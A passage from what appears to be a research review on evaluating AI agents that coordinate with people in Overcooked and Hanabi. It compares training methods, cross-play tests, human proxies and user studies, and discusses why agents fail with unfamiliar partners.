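In the human study, 73 people each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit with six agents, in random order, for 200 steps per agent. Besides CECP, the agents included self-play across environments, fictitious co-play and CoMeDi. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others. Participants rated it the most adaptive and found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

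CECP adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the nearer pot held one onion and another held two. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to use the nearer pot, since it could expect the partner to bring more onions. With a weak partner, it more often took its onion to the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues found information about the partner's skill in the agent's internal state, but less about what a particular partner was trying to do.

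More variety among the partners doesn't explain the result. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each collection acted in the same situations. Averaged over the five kitchens, CECP's partners had the lowest overall score, 0.299, and CoMeDi's had the highest, 0.429. But CECP's two most similar partners differed more from each other than the closest pair in any other collection. The measure covers only behaviour within a kitchen, and training across kitchens may matter more than either figure.

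### Why the scores don't form a league table

These studies use the same game, and often the same kitchens, but their scores aren't comparable. The table shows how fictitious co-play did with cloned human models in two of the studies. Where there are two numbers, there is one for each of the agent's two starting positions.

| Kitchen | Best result published before Yu and colleagues | Fictitious co-play in Yu and colleagues | Fictitious co-play in Ahmad and colleagues |
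|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 141 / 85 | 283 / 204 | 80 |
| Coordination Ring | 93 / 107 | 161 / 161 | 79 |
| Counter Circuit | 55 / 56 | 96 / 93 | 38 |

In Asymmetric Advantages, Yu and colleagues roughly doubled the best earlier score by reimplementing an existing method. Their own method added only another 13 to 18 points. Ahmad and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, while Yu and colleagues trained each policy for 100 million, which probably explains part of the gap between the last two columns. The two groups also used different training partners. A new method can therefore look much better than an old one just because its designers trained it longer or tuned it more carefully.

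Rankings can also reverse in tests with people. Hidden-utility self-play matched or beat its rivals in its designers' study, but had the lowest score in the CooT study. Volunteers in the first study explored what each agent did before trying for a high score, while those in the second played eight rounds in a row with each agent. The agents also came from different training runs, so we can't tell which difference reversed the order.

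### What each method expects of the person

The methods are easier to compare by the kind of person they prepare the agent for.

| Method | Training partners | Person the agent is prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of the agent | Someone who plays as it does |
| Cloned human model | An imitation of recorded players | Someone who plays much like those players |
| Fictitious co-play | Separate self-play agents and their earlier versions | Someone who wants a high score, whether skilled or not |
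| Hidden-utility self-play | Agents with random private rewards | Someone with a fixed preference about listed events |
| GAMMA | Partners from a generative model | Someone whose style resembles or blends recorded styles |
| CooT | Partners with private rewards, seen over several games | Someone whose preference stays the same for a few games |
| Self-play across environments | Copies of the agent in many kitchens | Someone who follows the same general rules |
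| CECP | Separate self-play agents in many kitchens | Someone who wants a high score in an unfamiliar kitchen |

None of these methods trains an agent with a partner that is learning how to work with it. The partners in hidden-utility self-play have no memory, so the agent's actions can't change how they respond to the same situation later. CooT learned from partners of this kind. Fictitious co-play uses partners with memory, which can react to earlier events in a game, but their networks are frozen and they start each game with no memory of previous ones.

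People learn as they play, which can make an agent look like a better partner than it is. Players trying to score as high as possible may adapt to whatever the agent does. When they are free to experiment instead, as in the first stage of Yu and colleagues' study, they find out whether the agent will adapt to them.

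## Do these tests measure disagreement over conventions?

In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues trained used only the upper of two pots, while people used both. An agent would wait for a person to serve soup from the upper pot while she was filling the lower one. The failure may come from a clash of conventions about which pot to use. It may also have happened because the agent never came across a half-filled lower pot in training, in which case it might have done just as badly with a copy of itself. Or the person may have been playing badly.

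An agent can score low with a person because their conventions are incompatible, because the person makes mistakes, or because the agent faces situations it never met in training. More varied training addresses unfamiliar situations, but an agent with the wrong convention needs to learn its partner's. Even the best agent may be unable to make up for the person's mistakes.

### Telling the causes apart

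The loss splits into two parts:

J* − J(π_H, π_R) = [J* − max_π J(π_H, π)] + [max_π J(π_H, π) − J(π_H, π_R)]

The first bracket is the team's loss from the human's own policy, and the second is the cooperative regret. Suppose the human in the two-signal game uses the red-for-A convention but slips 10 percent of the time, and the robot uses red-for-B. They earn 0.1, but would earn 0.9 if the robot used the best policy for her. Her slips account for 0.1 of the loss and the robot's policy for the other 0.8.

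When the partner is a program, a designer can estimate the avoidable and unavoidable parts of the loss by training an agent with that program, as Carroll and colleagues did with their human proxy. The best possible partner for the program would score at least as well as this trained agent, so the avoidable loss is at least the gap between the trained agent's score and that of the agent under test. A designer can't do this with a person, because the person would have to play millions of games.

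The avoidable loss still includes both losses from clashing conventions and losses from unfamiliar situations. To separate them, a researcher could have two copies of the agent continue from the point where it got stuck. The copies share all their conventions, so if they also get stuck, the agent can't handle that situation even without a clash of conventions.

It also helps to compare two equally skilled partners who differ only in convention. In the two-signal game, partners press the two buttons equally often under either convention, so any difference in the robot's score comes from how it interprets the presses. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible in kitchens, because a cook who walks the other way round also puts the agent in new positions.

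| Comparison | Clashing conventions | Human error | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with this very partner | Scores much higher | Scores low too | Scores much higher |
| Two copies of the agent play on from the failure | Recover | Recover | Fail too |
| Equally skilled partner who uses the agent's convention | Score recovers | Score stays low | Score recovers only if play returns to familiar situations |

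### How much comes from unfamiliar situations?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that when separately trained agents fail together in the original Overcooked, it is mostly because they face unfamiliar situations. They illustrate this with a variant of the Cat and Dog game. Alice sees the animal and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell which animal it is from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Yet agents from ten self-play runs failed with partners from other runs, because they had learned to respond only to particular buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with partners from all ten runs.

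Gessler and colleagues tested the explanation in Overcooked by training ten self-play agents per kitchen in the usual way and ten more with varied starting states. For the second group, they repeatedly had all ten agents play with one another and saved every tenth state of those games. Each agent then trained with a copy of itself, starting from states drawn at random from this collection, so it saw situations that unfamiliar partners create without ever training with one.

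| Kitchen | Usual training: self-play | Usual training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts shrank the gap by 87 percent in Forced Coordination, 58 percent in Counter Circuit and 40 percent in Coordination Ring. The other two kitchens had almost no gap even without varied starts. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

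Their results clearly show that unfamiliar situations matter, but the gap did not "nearly close" in every kitchen. In Coordination Ring, where it helps to agree on a direction, the gap is still 71 points. The agents' self-play score there also rose by 55 points, so part of the cross-play gain may come from greater skill at cooking. The agents never trained together, but they drew their starting points from the same collection, which may have made their habits more alike.

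### The case for the original game

Carroll and colleagues anticipated this explanation in 2019 and gave two reasons to doubt it. First, population training should prepare an agent for more situations than self-play does, but it didn't solve the problem. Second, the joint planner can plan from any position, so none is unfamiliar to it, but its score also dropped when it was paired with the human proxy.

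The planner's result is the better evidence, but it doesn't point to disagreement over conventions either, because much of the planner's loss came from misjudging its partner's speed. The comparisons above would also have to separate out this cause.

Other results favour the explanation that agents did worse because they met unfamiliar situations. For example, fictitious co-play gained a lot from training with unskilled partners. Carroll and colleagues themselves allowed that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

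The original game is a poor test of equilibrium selection, but it is still a reasonable test of whether an agent can work with people. People leave plates in odd places and change their minds, and an agent that can't cope with that is a poor partner, whatever causes the failure. Gessler and colleagues saw such failures when they tried the agents released with the original game. When a person put plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

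### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Unlike the original game, OvercookedV2 gives the players a reason to communicate. It limits how far each player can see and can randomize where they start. It also adds several ingredients and a sign showing which recipe to cook. In three new types of kitchen, only one player can see the sign.

- In *grounded coordination* kitchens, the informed player can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to both. This is a longer version of Cat and Dog.
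- In *test-time protocol* kitchens there is no such button, but both players learn whether a delivery was correct. They can guess once and build a code from the result, as in the repeated two-signal game.
- In *demo cook* kitchens, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed player can show what the recipe is by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The table gives average scores in the simpler kitchen of each type. Wrong deliveries cost points, so scores can be negative.

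| Kitchen type | Self-play agents with their own partners | Self-play agents in cross-play | Varied starts in cross-play | Other-play in cross-play | Fictitious co-play in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-time protocol | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Varied starts barely help in the first two kitchens, where agents invent arbitrary codes such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with strangers, these agents stall or keep delivering the wrong soup. In the demo cook kitchen, varied starts close most of the gap, presumably because the ingredient in the pot already shows what to cook. But they hardly reduce the gap in the larger demo cook kitchen.

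Some of the low scores have other causes. Fictitious co-play agents averaged only 22 to 64 points in self-play in these three kitchens, so they had trouble with the task or with partners unlike those in their training. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the grounded kitchens but didn't test it. They also didn't test people, who might signal naturally by holding up an onion when they want onion soup.

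### Equal scores, unequal partners

Hanabi has hidden information, and its limited hints carry much more information if players agree on what they imply. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that agents trained in separate runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together. But it is hard to pinpoint why a team failed in a complex game, so Hayler and colleagues tested language models on much smaller games. They caution that even in Cat and Dog, a failure doesn't show whether a model reasoned badly about its partner or didn't notice that no convention existed.

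People can also notice problems that the score doesn't reflect. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two bots. One was an other-play agent of the kind that had outscored a self-play bot when paired with people in 2020. The other, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. The two bots' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants preferred SmartBot on all seven questions about matters such as trust, understanding and skill. They were split only on which bot took more mental effort, and their comments suggest that the other-play agent sometimes took little effort because they had given up on it.

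Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the other-play agent. Over three games, they scored 57, 68 and 70 points with it and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

The 19 more experienced players rated the other-play agent lower than the ten novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One would expect this if experienced players rely on conventions that the other-play agent ignores. One participant complained that the agent threw away the information they had given it. Scores also rose significantly from the first set of games to the second, probably because people adapted, so a decent score may not show how much of the adjusting the person did. But with 29 people and uncontrolled decks, the study can't establish that the bots were equally good.

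### Test partners made from human games

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built four human proxies for Hanabi, two for games with two players and two for games with three. They started by cloning players from 147,621 games on the website hanab.live. Then they improved each clone through self-play while penalizing it for moving away from human play. Training minimizes

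(1 − λ) · L_game + λ · D(π_clone, π_proxy)

L_game is the usual loss for learning to score well, D measures how much the proxy's action probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

Unfamiliar situations can ruin a game of Hanabi too. Before their extra training, the three-player clones scored 0 in 71 percent of games with copies of themselves, although copies can't disagree about conventions. The finished proxies, which had that training, scored 0 in only 0.3 percent.

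Researchers who enter the challenge get only 3,079 of the human games. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on a server and allow each registered entry a single run of 1,000 games, to prevent researchers from tailoring agents to the proxies. The table gives two-player results, with prediction errors for human games the agents hadn't seen.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score | Prediction error |
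|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 0 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0 | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 0 | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 0 | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone, outside the data limit | Full data set | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |

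The clone predicts human moves best but scores worst. It learned from the same community as the proxies, so a different convention is unlikely to explain its low score. Its errors probably lead to situations that its 1,858 training games didn't cover.

For other-play, the last row is a rough stand-in for an agent trained with its own test partner. It shows that a better-suited agent could gain at least 8.7 points with these proxies, so the proxies' mistakes can't explain most of other-play's loss. Other-play's median is also five points above its mean, because many games go well but others go very badly.

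In Overcooked, fictitious co-play did better with people than an agent trained with a cloned human model, but in Hanabi it scored well below such an agent. Training with partners of varying skill can prepare an agent for unusual situations without teaching it what a Hanabi player means by a hint. But Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one fictitious co-play agent, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

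They also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 with and without a written description of the players' conventions. This is close to comparing two agents that differ only in convention. The description raised the model's two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91, but it still scored 0 in at least half the games. With three players, the average barely changed, from 14.38 to 14.62. Each figure comes from only 100 games, and the model is now old.

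### Do the substitutes predict results with people?

Cross-play compares training runs with one another, so it can't reveal a habit that all of them share. If every agent uses only the upper pot, the agents coordinate perfectly with each other but not with a person who fills the lower one. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes a stricter test, in which agents from different implementations of the same algorithm play together. The test first discards implementations with poor self-play scores, so that poor training isn't mistaken for incompatibility. But agents from different implementations can also share habits.

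In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots' scores in bot-only games predict what people think of them. They had 241 people each play Hanabi with two of eight bots and rate the teamwork. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the ratings, excluding a bot that moved at random.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
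|---|---|
| Variety of the bot's actions | 0.30 |
| Cross-play with the same algorithm | 0.23 |
| Score with people | 0.20 |
| Self-play | 0.17 |
| Cross-play with other algorithms | 0.05 (not significant) |

These correlations understate how well a measure can rank bots. Each bot has a single cross-play score, which can't account for people rating the same bot differently. The figure for cross-play with the same algorithm also leaves out the rule-based bots, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, cross-play with other algorithms ranked the bots poorly. The other-play agent had the highest score, 16.4, but got low ratings, while level-4 off-belief learning scored 13.5 and was among the best rated.

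Obvious blunders help explain the ratings. Participants could click a button whenever a bot's move seemed questionable. Of the clicks after a bot played a card, 43 percent were for cards the bot should have known it couldn't play. People can dislike a partner for such moves even if they agree with the bot on what every hint means.

Human proxies did better on this comparison. Off-belief learning beat other-play by 7.1 points with the challenge's proxies and by 8.2 with Clone Bot, which Hu and colleagues built from games on another website. The participants' ratings also favored off-belief learning. But ratings measure something different from scores, and a comparison of only two methods is weak evidence for trusting a proxy.

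The proxies also don't represent all players. The hanab.live players all follow the H-group conventions, a written collection of strategies that people who play at home may not know. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that players combine these strategies in different ways. They checked that the proxies play well with the clones, predict human moves nearly as well as the clones do, and give hints about as often as people do. All these checks use data from the same community, and Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate test is to have people play with the proxies.

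In one such test, reported in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents built from human data outscored human experts when each played with a range of unfamiliar people. Experts who had played for more than 500 hours still clearly outscored the agents when their partner was another expert. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that even highly skilled players do best with a partner who plays the same way.

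Some researchers now use several measures. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) evaluates agents in the original Overcooked kitchens with other agents, models that imitate humans, and real people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) observes that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings hold with people, and plans to do so with 100 participants and four types of agent. Each participant will also play alone to measure individual skill. The researchers could also separate clashing conventions from unfamiliar situations by saving the moments when a team gets stuck and letting two copies of the agent continue from there.
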